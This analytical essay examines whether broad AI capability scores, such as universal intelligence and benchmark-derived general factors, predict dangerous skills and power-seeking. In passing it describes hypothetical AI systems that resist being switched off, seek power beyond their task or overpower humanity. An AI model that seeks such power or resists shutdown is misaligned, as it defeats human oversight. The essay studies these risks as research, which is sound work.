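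In reply, tailcalled argued that a world without order is mostly a world without common tasks. A program can be good at Go in general because all games of Go have things in common, such as the empty board at the start, the rules for deciding the winner and recurring patterns of play. Factoring has none of these, and people use quite different algorithms for the two problems, though both need computing power. In tailcalled's view, AIXI would probably do worse than a program that checks which problem it faces and then runs the right specialist method.

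The disagreement about simplicity may not matter much, because the four strings that occur in the three-digit example are simple and also share a pattern, so either explanation fits. The reply understates how much Zoellner's example weakens premise 2. Computing power is a shared means, as premise 1 predicts, but a program does not learn how to get more of it by playing Go or factoring numbers. tailcalled's program with two specialist methods would have an excellent average score even though the methods might have almost nothing in common, so a high average over many tasks does not prove shared skill.

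### Why the theorems can't supply the missing step

The power-seeking theorems don't support premise 2, because the premise is about differences in competence and the theorems assume an agent that is already as competent as possible. POWER compares positions, assuming the same flawless play in all of them. The theorems can show that an agent has more POWER with internet access than in a locked room, but not how much more dangerous an agent becomes as it gets more competent. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), by contrast, proposes a measure for any machine that compares agents across the same collection of environments.

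Less formal versions of the thesis make a similar assumption. *Instrumental convergence*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, assumes that a realistic amount of computing power is enough to find good policies, but for premise 2, finding them is the difficult part.

Turner and colleagues also give a second definition of power, which uses the best policy the agent knows, so power rises with skill. In a talk, Alexander Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, described the similar idea of asking how well an agent's own learning algorithm could achieve many different goals.

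Ben Pace, an audience member, asked how to tell which plans a human can find. Turner suggested limiting the information the algorithm receives or the time it has to search, but said he had no clean answers yet. Premise 2 implies that a system becomes able to find routes to power as its general skill improves, so defending it requires an answer to Pace's question for AI systems.

The second definition is also an average over goals, so it may barely change when an agent learns to reach the outcome that matters. Suppose there are ten final outcomes, each with a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent learns to reach them one at a time. Once it can reach $k$ of them, its expected reward is $k/(k+1)$, which is 0.900 for nine outcomes and 0.909 for all ten.

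If only the tenth outcome is catastrophic, learning it raises the agent's catastrophic potential from zero to its maximum but raises its average power by less than 0.01. If the agent learns the catastrophic outcome first, its catastrophic potential is already at its maximum when its average power is 0.5. So even a definition of power that accounts for skill does not determine how skill relates to the largest possible harm.

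### The chess-engine test

A chess program is a good test of whether skill at gaining useful things in one setting carries over to another. In chess, having more pieces (material) and more available moves (mobility) usually helps, whether a player wants to checkmate the opponent, hold a draw or get a particular pawn across the board. Suicide chess, where the aim is to lose all one's pieces, is an exception, but material and mobility serve enough goals to count as convergent means on the board.

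The best chess engines play far better than any human, but this gives them no power outside the game. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) note that a chess program knows nothing about the rest of the world, including what the pieces look like. They ask why superhuman game-playing systems such as AlphaGo and AlphaZero don't threaten humanity. Either these systems would need more of the intelligence they already have to become a threat, or that intelligence is too specific to games.

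Even a perfect chess engine would only choose chess moves. The engine can plan, because it searches through sequences of moves, and it has a crude model of another agent, because its search assumes that the opponent will reply well. But its model of the world covers only the board, so it can't represent that it is a machine or that someone could switch it off. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because its model includes both facts.

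This result doesn't refute the larger argument. An engine would score close to zero on a broad set of tests, and it is close to harmless, so a general score correctly rates its risk as low. But a high score can mislead if the tasks are all of one kind. AlphaZero used one learning algorithm to master chess, shogi and Go. A successor that mastered a thousand board games would have a high average over a thousand tasks but still not know how to open a bank account. Premise 2 therefore needs tasks that require some understanding of the world in which the system could gain power.

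### Two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon discuss chess as part of a broader objection to the argument that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction. They reconstruct that argument from two claims. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Müller and Cannon accept both claims but argue that "intelligence" means something different in each, so the argument that combines them is invalid.

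The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one has. The claim about control concerns general intelligence of the human kind, which includes the ability to step back from a task and see it in a wider frame. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. A Go program that plans to rob a bank so that it can bribe its opponent has stepped outside the frame of the game, and they ask why such a program couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

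In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the program could consider the thought and reject it. For an agent that cares only about winning at Go, "better" means "leads to more wins", so the idea that something else is better is false. Greater intelligence would help it avoid that mistake. Häggström concludes that instrumental intelligence is enough for both claims. He concedes that his reply would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then act on, though he doubts this.

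In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung makes the related point that a system can understand morality without caring about it. For example, a superintelligence could write excellent ethics papers even if its only goal were to make paperclips.

Müller and Cannon's paper also drew criticism in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a discussion on LessWrong. One reader offered as a counterexample a version of AIXI with limited computation, which would be superintelligent across many environments but never change its goal. The response was that AIXI can't reason about its goals. That may preserve Müller and Cannon's point about reflection, but it also implies that great skill in many environments doesn't require reflection on goals. The example shows only that the combination is possible in theory, since even this version needs more computation than the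 universe could provide.

An argument about test scores can set the moral dispute aside, because catastrophic potential doesn't depend on a system's goals. The point about frames still matters, since a system can't seek resources outside its task unless it can reason about things outside that task. Häggström is right that widening the frame can be another instrumental skill, but some instrumentally skilled systems, such as chess engines, lack it.

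Dung adds in a footnote that an AI system might be able to overpower humanity without being superintelligent, if it were superior in some strategically important domains. This favours the counter-claim, because a system could excel in those domains and still have modest average capability across all domains.

### Skills that carry over

Premise 2 can rest only on skills that both ordinary work and most routes to power require, such as planning. Someone organising a product launch has to work out what is missing, put the steps in order and adapt when a supplier drops out. Organising a large fraud requires much the same. Planning also includes recognising when the problem has changed, as Müller and Cannon's general does. The skill carries over only if the planner understands enough of the world to see what it could use there, and the chess engine does not.

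Both kinds of project also involve other people. A salesperson, a teacher and a con artist all have to judge what a particular person believes and wants, whereas a chess engine can choose its moves by assuming that its opponent will play well. In a comment on tailcalled's post, jacob_cannell pointed out that even friendship increases a person's options, because friends bring support, invitations and business opportunities.

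Learning may be the most important of the shared skills, because it can produce the others. In tailcalled's words, "figure out generally useful tricks" is itself a generally useful subtask. The best answer to the objection that power often requires special skills is that a good learner could acquire them, even those it didn't learn from ordinary work, such as how to break into a particular kind of network.

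But learning takes time, information and opportunities to practise. Talent alone won't reveal an unpublished flaw in software that the system can't examine, and reading about a laboratory technique may not be enough to make it work. Premise 2 is therefore most plausible for a system that can take its time and choose among many routes to power, and least plausible when success depends on one piece of special knowledge that the system needs immediately.

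## What a simplicity-weighted score registers

Premise 3 is that a broad score, or one that weights tasks by their simplicity, registers the skills that help a system gain power. Universal intelligence is the best-known simplicity-weighted score. Nobody can compute it, but its formula is explicit enough to work out which skills would raise an agent's score and which would leave it almost unchanged.

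### The formula

Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ as

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The agent $\pi$ is any rule that takes everything the agent has seen so far and gives its next action, or a probability for each possible action. An environment $\mu$ returns an observation and a reward after each action. In a simple example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns money when it is right. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. The measure includes only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, so $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ lies between 0 and 1.

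The set $E$ contains every environment of this kind whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(\mu)$ of an environment $\mu$ is the length in bits of its shortest program on a chosen universal computer, called the reference machine. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.

The weights are unequal for two reasons. $E$ is infinite, so its members can't all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter also want the measure to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ fits the same four numbers but continues with 58, which would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. If simple environments count for more, an agent that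 expects simple patterns does better on average. The no-free-lunch theorems don't apply here because they assume equal weights.

Complexity is different from difficulty, since an environment can have an intricate structure and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. It is also different from danger. The formula has no term for harm, because $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ counts only the agent's own reward. Below, "dangerous task" means a task that requires a dangerous capability to do well.

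### A dangerous skill worth a millionth

Suppose there are only three tasks, and that the longest to describe is the dangerous one. Two agents score as follows:

| Task | Length | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First harmless task | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Second harmless task | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Dangerous task | 20 bits | 0.00000095 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.3375 | 0.3000 |

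Agent A ranks higher, though only agent B can do the dangerous task. Mastering that task adds less than a millionth to B's total, as much as B would gain by raising its score on the first task from 0.8 to 0.800004. B would overtake A only if the dangerous task had a program of four bits or fewer. A plain average ranks B higher, at 0.87 to A's 0.60, so in this example weighting by simplicity makes the score a worse guide to danger than weighting the tasks equally.

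An agent can have a nearly perfect total and still be unable to do the dangerous task. If it scores 1, 1 and 0 on the three tasks, with the 0 on the dangerous one, its total falls short of the maximum by less than a millionth.

One can also read the score as an agent's expected reward when its task is chosen at random. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain technical conditions, any weighted measure of this type equals an agent's performance in one combined environment. In the example, the agent would enter that environment without knowing which task it would face. It would have a one in four chance of getting the first task, a one in eight chance of getting the second and about a one in a million chance of getting the dangerous one. Otherwise it would get no task and earn nothing. A skill needed only for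 a rarely chosen task adds little to the expected reward, however catastrophic its use could be.

The same paper shows how to combine several agents into one that randomly chooses, once, at the start, which of them to imitate. Its score is the weighted average of theirs. If it chooses A with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01, its total is 0.3371, almost the same as A's, but on one run in a hundred it can do everything that B can.

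Narrow experts score badly on $\Upsilon$. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, IBM's world-class chess machine, below a very basic learner. The learner keeps a table of which action has produced the most reward after each observation, and tries a random action 10 per cent of the time. This is a sensible ranking of general intelligence, because the learner can exploit simple regularities in many environments. But a system that could only design pathogens, and did so as well as Deep Blue played chess, would also rank below the learner.

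A dangerous system may not need to understand its task. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proves that for every agent and every deterministic environment, another agent can earn the same reward by replaying the first agent's actions and ignoring everything it observes. Alexander uses this to show that no single deterministic environment can measure intelligence. It also means that a fixed list of steps can match an expert wherever the target responds predictably, as unpatched software might, even though the list would score close to zero on $\Upsilon$.

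### Whether complex environments count

A defender of premise 3 can reply that three tasks are too few. Legg and Hutter note that an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. Most dangerous tasks are probably found in complex environments. Alexander doubts that these environments matter to the score. He points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, and claims without proof that performance in the few simpler ones almost completely determines the score. If he is right, the score mostly reflects how agents do in environments defined by very short programs.

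A single 100-bit environment has a negligible weight, about $8\times10^{-31}$. But the number of such environments is enormous, so finding their joint weight requires counting them.

One family of environments has an environment for every binary string. Each shows the agent its string once, then gives a reward of 1 if the agent repeats the string exactly and 0 otherwise. A program for one of these environments can encode the string's length, followed by the string itself. In an efficient code, the number 128 takes only 14 bits, including the information about where the number ends. The program for a particular 128-digit string is then 142 bits long, and its weight is about $2\times10^{-43}$. But there are $2^{128}$ such strings, so their combined weight is $2^{-14}$, or 1 part in 16,384.

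The length of the string has dropped out of the joint weight, and only the cost of announcing it remains. On any reference machine with this property, and up to a fixed factor, the joint weight of the strings of length $n$ is

$$2^{n}\times 2^{-(n+K(n))}=2^{-K(n)}$$

Here $K(n)$ is the length of the shortest program for the number $n$. It usually grows only a little faster than the logarithm of $n$, so the joint weight shrinks only a little faster than $1/n$. With the Elias delta code used above, strings of 128 digits or more hold exactly one eighth of the total weight, and strings of 32,768 digits or more still hold a sixteenth.

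A machine that can only spell out strings is not a universal computer, but a universal computer could use the first bit of each program to choose between this scheme and ordinary programming, which would halve the weights. Strings of 128 digits or more would then account for at least about 6 per cent of the total weight. A few of them might have programs of 100 bits or fewer, but far too few such programs exist to cover more than a minute fraction of the strings. Alexander's claim is therefore too strong for this machine.

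The claim may well be correct on other machines. Each extra bit that the spelling scheme requires halves its share, so ten more bits would reduce it from one eighth to 1 part in 8,192. The total weight is finite on every machine, so environments beyond some length hardly matter. That length depends on the machine, and 100 bits is not a special cutoff.

For premise 3, it matters more which agents benefit from this joint weight. An agent that remembers whatever it is shown earns the full reward in every environment of the family, so it earns the entire eighth contributed by the long strings. Memorising one 128-digit string and always answering with it adds about $2\times10^{-43}$ to an agent's score. Complex environments can therefore count for a good deal, but an agent gains from them almost entirely by learning what they contain rather than knowing it beforehand.

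Whole fields of knowledge can likewise have almost no effect on the score. Suppose every string beginning with a certain sequence of 50 binary digits stands for a task involving one make of industrial control system. There are infinitely many such tasks, but those with strings of 128 digits or more have a combined weight of only about $10^{-16}$, because they all begin with the same 50 digits. Fifty bits is about six characters of ordinary computer text, much shorter than the manual for such a system.

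So $\Upsilon$ can reward broad learning ability without registering any particular dangerous skill. This gives premise 3 some support, since learning is one of the shared skills the common-subtasks argument relies on. But the agent in the example learns the string because the environment shows it. A high score is evidence that a system could acquire a dangerous skill where its surroundings supply the information. It is very weak evidence about what the system already knows, and that knowledge may be all a person needs to misuse the system.

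Alexander proposes to avoid the bias towards simple environments by comparing two agents through an election, in which each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it. A mathematical device called an ultrafilter determines which groups of voters are large enough to win. With a "free" ultrafilter, the kind he favours, no finite group of voters can decide the result. A dangerous skill that helps in only a thousand environments would therefore not change a system's rank, whereas under $\Upsilon$ it would count for something, though perhaps very little. The method cannot be used in practice, because free ultrafilters exist but it is impossible to specify one.

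### The choice of reference machine

The complexities used in $\Upsilon$ depend on the choice of reference machine, though part of the measure's appeal is that it seems to leave nothing to the tester's taste. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (Halmes, 2013) lists the lack of an arbitrarily defined score as an advantage of complexity-based tests over IQ tests. Any universal computer can simulate any other if it first receives a suitable program, so changing the reference machine alters the complexity of every object by at most a fixed number of bits. Mathematicians often ignore such constants, but in $\Upsilon$ the constant is in an exponent, where ten bits change a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

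A small change to the reference machine is enough to reverse the ranking of agents A and B. Suppose a new machine runs the dangerous task whenever a program begins with 0, and treats the rest of the program as one for the old machine whenever it begins with 1. The dangerous task is now one bit long and has a weight of 0.5. The two harmless tasks each become one bit longer, so their weights fall to 0.125 and 0.0625. Agent A now totals about 0.17 and agent B 0.65. The formula is the same, and the tester can still call the weights a measure of simplicity, but she has in effect weighted the score by risk without saying so.

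Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how far this can go. They use a slightly different version of $\Upsilon$, which discounts later rewards and admits a larger class of environments. Mixing extra weight for any single environment from that class into any universal weighting produces another universal weighting. In one of their examples, the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", where the reward is 1 forever, or to "hell", where it is 0 forever. They give this environment a weight of 0.999 and leave 0.001 for everything else. Every agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action.

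AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score arbitrarily close to zero on another. Conversely, any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some weighting. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

The results apply directly to premise 3, because someone who says that simplicity makes a separate weighting for danger unnecessary has already chosen a weighting by choosing the machine. That choice can also hide danger. Alexander observes that one could contrive a machine that assigns unfairly high complexity to a class of environments, such as those whose first observation is an odd number, so that they barely affect the score. A tester could do the same, perhaps without noticing, to every environment that contains a computer network.

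The obvious defence is to require a natural machine. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to find one by looking at how easily universal machines simulate one another, which failed because the probabilities he was looking for don't exist. They also consider a rule that each machine must be able to simulate the other with a short program. This rule would exclude some rigged machines. In the example of agents A and B, the new machine can run old programs with one extra bit, but a simulation of the new machine on the old one has to include the program for the dangerous task. A 20-bit task would add little to the simulation's length, but a detailed model of a national power grid would make it enormous, and the rule would exclude the machine. Leike and Hutter object that someone still has to pick the machine that serves as the standard.

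Rigged machines are artificial, and Legg and Hutter expect that switching from one simple machine to another would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, expect the choice to matter more for agents of limited ability. For example, a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists, and one resembling Prolog would give more weight to environments with logical rules. If a tester wants a complex machine, Legg and Veness recommend one that resembles the real world, so that the weight of each challenge reflects how likely an agent is to meet it.

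Even that machine wouldn't weight tasks by danger. If one task in a million gives an AI system the opportunity to cause a catastrophe, a realistic machine gives such tasks a weight of one in a million. A tester concerned with risk would multiply the likelihood of each task by the harm that could result, but the machine supplies only the likelihood.

### Versions that a computer can run

Practical tests need a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. Legg and Hutter suggest two, Leonid Levin's $Kt$ complexity and Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed prior, which count a program's running time as well as its length. The C-Test, which asks for the next or missing letter in a series, already uses Levin's measure. According to Halmes, scores on it are closely related to IQ. Legg and Hutter's main criticism of the C-Test is that test takers only observe and predict, and never act on an environment.

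Legg and Veness built a test that generates random programs in a minimal programming language, treats each program as an environment and averages the rewards that an agent earns. The average needs no explicit simplicity weights because long programs come up less often. They tested six kinds of agent, from one that acts at random to MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. After episodes of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in the expected order, with MC-AIXI first. In shorter episodes, MC-AIXI no longer came first because its complicated model of the environment takes longer to learn. So even on a single reference machine, the ranking can depend on the length of the episodes.

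Legg and Veness also examined the programs. Almost 40 per cent had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more. This agrees modestly with the counting argument, since complex environments kept some of the weight. It doesn't test Alexander's figure of 100 bits, because 20 symbols of this language are only about 60 bits. Programs of fewer than five symbols produced nothing very interesting, and many of those with 30 seemed incomprehensible to the researchers.

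### Resources and rivals

Premise 3 requires more than learning ability, because the argument also counts planning, prediction and persuasion among the skills that lead to power. Whether $\Upsilon$ measures those skills depends on what the highly weighted environments contain.

Legg and Hutter describe two very simple environments. In the first, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one, so it has to remember what it just did. The second is a playground slide. The agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for one about 16 times as large. It must look two steps ahead to see that climbing is better. The environment with heaven and hell is also simple, and its hell resembles shutdown in the theorems about power because the agent can never leave it.

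Short programs can therefore pose abstract versions of problems that matter for gaining power, such as giving something up now to get more later, so $\Upsilon$ registers prediction and elementary planning. But neither the slide nor the alternating game contains property that the agent could acquire, an opponent who wants the same property, or anyone to persuade.

A short program might nevertheless generate an entire world. Legg and Hutter see no evidence that a computer couldn't simulate the physical universe, and its basic laws might be short to write down. If so, an environment with markets, armies and software companies could have a much shorter description than a list of its contents. But besides the laws, the program must specify where in the universe the agent is, which events count as its observations and actions, and what earns it a reward, and nobody knows how many bits that would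 take.

The computable versions mostly exclude such worlds. Levin's measure adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so running a simulation for a trillion steps adds 40 bits and cuts its weight by a factor of about a trillion. Legg and Veness allow each environment 1,000 steps of computation per round, too few to simulate an economy or even one competent negotiator, and discard programs that exceed the limit.

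In 2011 José Hernández-Orallo, David Dowe and colleagues objected that on many reference machines an agent has almost no chance of meeting other agents, although much of real-world intelligence consists of dealing with them. To address this, they proposed the Darwin-Wallace distribution, which is inspired by evolution and favours environments populated by other agents that have survived competition. They acknowledged that the distribution leaves many choices open and cannot be computed. As a practical substitute, they suggested building tests in stages, with agents certified at one level serving as companions or opponents in the test for the next.

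A score based on such environments would register much more of what premise 3 requires. To do well, an agent would have to anticipate what others will do, and often compete with them or find allies. Those abilities matter most for loss of control. The change helps much less with measuring specialised knowledge, since an agent that outwits a population of evolved programs may still know nothing about viruses or power grids. It also gives up the idea that simplicity alone can set the weights, because Hernández-Orallo and colleagues chose environments for what they contain, as does a tester who gives extra weight to dangerous tasks.

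## Whether dangerous skills rise with general scores

Nobody can compute universal intelligence, so in practice premise 3 is a claim about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The premise holds if an AI system's average score on many ordinary benchmarks indicates how well it would do on dangerous tasks. Researchers can check this because thousands of language models now have scores on the same benchmarks. Most of their work examines how closely scores on different ordinary benchmarks agree, and less of it examines dangerous skills.

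### Extracting a general factor

Picture a table with a row for each language model and a column for each test. Principal component analysis is one way to summarise it. Researchers first rescale each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a test with widely spread marks doesn't dominate. They then look for the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from one language model to the next. If $z_i$ is the list of rescaled scores for language model $i$, and there are $m$ of them, the researchers choose the weights $w$ to maximise

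$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(w\cdot z_i)^2\qquad\text{with}\quad w\cdot w=1$$

This weighted sum is the first principal component. If all its weights are positive, a language model that does well on most tests gets a high value, which researchers usually interpret as general capability. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most across models while being uncorrelated with the first.

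A first component that explains most of the variance sounds like a discovery about the nature of AI, but it mostly restates the average correlation between tests. If each of $p$ tests has the same correlation $r$ with every other, the first component's share of the variance is

$$\frac{1+(p-1)\,r}{p}$$

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) analysed 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.675. If every pair of benchmarks had that correlation, the first principal component would explain 70.2 per cent of the variance in scores. The paper reports 70.8 per cent.

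The first component can also explain most of the variance in a set of tests without reflecting every skill they measure. Suppose nine tests have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, and a tenth, of offensive cyber skill, has no correlation with any of them. The first component then explains 74 per cent of the variance in all ten tests, but language models' scores on it have no correlation with their cyber skill. Researchers have to test a dangerous skill to find out whether a general score reflects it.

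Factor analysis, which comes from psychology, starts from a hypothesis about hidden causes:

$$x=Lf+e$$

Here $x$ is a language model's list of scores and $f$ is its level on each hidden factor. The loadings $L$ set how strongly each factor affects each test, and $e$ is the part of each score specific to that test. With one factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 produce a correlation of 0.72. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that principal component analysis in effect sets $e$ to zero. Its components therefore absorb quirks of individual tests, such as a confusingly worded instruction.

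An analyst who finds several factors can rotate them, which means describing the same data with different axes. The fit doesn't change, but one large factor and two small ones may become three medium-sized factors that correlate with one another. A study that reports three factors may therefore be consistent with one that reports a dominant general factor.

### The studies of 2023 and 2024

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. Three factors together explained 82 per cent of the variance, and the researchers interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (the ability to predict the next piece of a text). They concluded that the capabilities of language models "are not monolithic". But the three factors correlated with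 one another, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.51, and all three tended to be higher in larger language models. The sample was very small for this kind of analysis, and their statistical model scored 0.70 on a standard index of fit, where the usual minimum is 0.90.

A general factor was much easier to see in a larger sample. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) used 12 tests and 591 language models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 among tests of human mental ability. The data didn't support the four separate abilities they had expected based on a theory of human intelligence. They settled on a general factor, which accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance, and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. The general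 factor had a correlation of 0.54 with a language model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

Two of their results bear on dangerous skills. One knowledge test, which mixed questions on computer security, marketing and general facts, correlated at 0.98 or more with their tests of health knowledge and of law and ethics. So language models that know more about one field seem to know more about most others. The lowest correlation in the study, 0.35, was between two tests of elementary mathematics. Both were short and so somewhat unreliable, but correcting for that raises the correlation only to about 0.44. A test's subject is evidently a poor guide to which other tests it will correlate with.

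In 2024 Ruan and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 language models on seven benchmarks. Kearns reports that the first component explained about 80 per cent of the variance and the first three explained 96.7 per cent. The first three of seven components always explain at least 43 per cent, so the 96.7 per cent is a little less striking than it looks. Ruan and colleagues mainly wanted to use the components to predict how stronger language models would do on harder tasks. Their forecasts were more accurate than those based on parameter count or on compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training.

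### How much of the factor is size

Larger language models tend to do better at nearly everything, so a general factor might measure little more than size. Kearns examined this with 4,395 language models and 19 tasks, from detecting sarcasm to recognising the shape that a piece of code draws. The rank correlation between two tasks, which measures how similarly the models rank on both, averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.93.

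Kearns then predicted each task's scores from parameter count alone, subtracted the predictions and correlated what was left. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated. The largest component's share of the variance fell from about 62 to 49 per cent. Size explains a good part of the agreement between tests, but a substantial general factor remains among language models of equal size. Some of the remaining agreement may come from things that parameter count doesn't capture, such as the amount of training text.

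Kearns goes further and describes the dominant factor as a proxy for size. In an ordinary factor analysis of the 19 tasks, one factor explained 72 per cent of the tasks' shared variance. Kearns's own statistical model instead lets size influence the factors and relates ability to scores by an S-shaped curve, since a score can't exceed 100 per cent or fall much below the level of guessing. Its three largest factors explained 41, 36 and 14 per cent.

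I don't think the comparison supports the conclusion, because the S-shaped curve seems to have caused the difference. Kearns also fitted a version that used the curve but left out size, and its three largest factors explained 41, 37 and 14 per cent, almost the same as before. Size accounted for about 47 per cent of the variation in the original dominant factor, which is not enough to make the two interchangeable.

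Another of Kearns's experiments is closer to what premise 3 requires. It imitates the situation of a tester who knows how the strongest language models do on ordinary tasks and wants to infer a skill that nobody has tested in them. Kearns set aside one task at a time and estimated the models' general abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the weaker 80 per cent of models to work out how those abilities related to scores on the set-aside task, and from this predicted the scores of the top 20 per cent.

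The average squared error was 1.16 with Kearns's factors, 1.47 with principal components and 3.56 with parameter count alone. The difference between the first two could easily be chance, but both predicted much better than parameter count. The error also varied greatly between tasks. With Kearns's factors, it was 0.08 for questions about a table of penguins and 5.9 for puzzles about when someone could have done something. General ability can therefore predict one untested skill very well and another badly, and the tester may not know in advance which skills it will predict well.

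### Epoch's index and its second dimension

The best-known general score in current use is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, calculates it from 41 benchmarks. A plain average wouldn't work, because few language models have taken all 41, and old benchmarks become too easy to separate new systems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, deals with this by placing language models and benchmarks on a single scale. The approach resembles item response theory, which Epoch AI describes as a way to compare students who sat different exams. In the standard form of that theory, a language model with capability $C_m$ has an expected score on a benchmark of difficulty $D_b$ of

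$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A language model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* presents the method as a way to detect sudden accelerations in AI progress as well as to compare systems.

The index gives each language model a single number because its statistical model allows only one. To see how much information this loses, Epoch AI compared the benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. (Epoch AI gives the number of benchmarks as both 15 and 17.) It reports a median of 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds, although another passage of its analysis reverses these figures. The index's median correlation with the benchmarks was 0.90, but the lowest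 was 0.46. These last two correlations are somewhat too high as measures of the index's accuracy, because each benchmark is also used to calculate the index.

A fairer test is whether the index's underlying capability scores can predict a measure they weren't built from, such as time horizons. The research non-profit METR calculates these from the length of the software tasks an AI system can complete. According to a reader's notes on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the combined score predicted these time horizons better than single benchmarks typically did; the median benchmark explained 62 per cent of the variation. This supports the use of a broad score, at least for software work.

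Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that, once the dominant dimension is removed, the main remaining pattern is a second dimension it calls "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. The reader's notes describe this as being good at code and bad at everything else. If that is roughly right, one of two language models with the same index value could be more dangerous because it codes better, since breaking into computer systems depends heavily on coding skill. The index could understate that danger because the model's weaker results elsewhere lower its general score.

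### Hazardous knowledge

The most direct evidence for premise 3 comes from Ren and colleagues, who examined whether supposed safety tests measure safety. They took the first principal component of their 12 capability benchmarks as a general score and compared it with results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions that tests knowledge someone could misuse.

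The signs of their figures are easy to misread. Ren and colleagues adjusted every test so that a higher mark means greater safety, so a language model that answers more of the hazardous questions correctly gets a lower mark. The correlations they published are therefore negative, although hazardous knowledge rises with general capability. The last two columns below reverse the sign:

| Subject | Published correlation with general score | Hazardous knowledge and general score | Hazardous knowledge and training compute |
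|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | −87.5% | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | −81.1% | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | −86.0% | 0.860 | 0.857 |

These correlations are high, but so are those for ordinary benchmarks. The general score explained 70.8 per cent of the variance in the 12 ordinary benchmarks, which implies a typical correlation of about 0.84 between a benchmark and the score. The correlations for the three hazardous subjects fall on either side of that figure. For the language models of 2024, then, a test of hazardous knowledge behaved almost exactly like another test of general capability, and a tester who already knew the general score would have learned little about relative danger by adding it.

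This is good support for premise 3 as far as knowledge is concerned. A language model learns facts about viruses in much the same way as it learns facts about history, by training on large amounts of text, and so one would expect the two to rise together. But answering questions about a dangerous procedure is different from helping someone to carry it out, and different again from carrying it out unaided. (Whether a system is inclined to use what it knows is a separate matter, and Ren and colleagues found that measures of propensity relate to capability in various ways.)

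The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, later studied viral recovery, which means recreating a virus from scratch. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol as those who had only the internet, and that AISI tested the capability in a real laboratory. The result shows that AI can supply a dangerous skill that people lack. But the research compared people with and without AI rather than AI systems with high and low general scores, so it doesn't show whether a general score would have predicted the effect.

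### What a correlation leaves open

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one test that a straight-line prediction from the other explains. A correlation of 0.73 therefore leaves about 47 per cent of the variation unexplained (0.73² = 0.53). Part of that could be random error in the tests rather than real differences in skill, but the tests that Ilić and Gignac used were very reliable, and correcting for their typical error only reduces the unexplained share to about 43 per cent.

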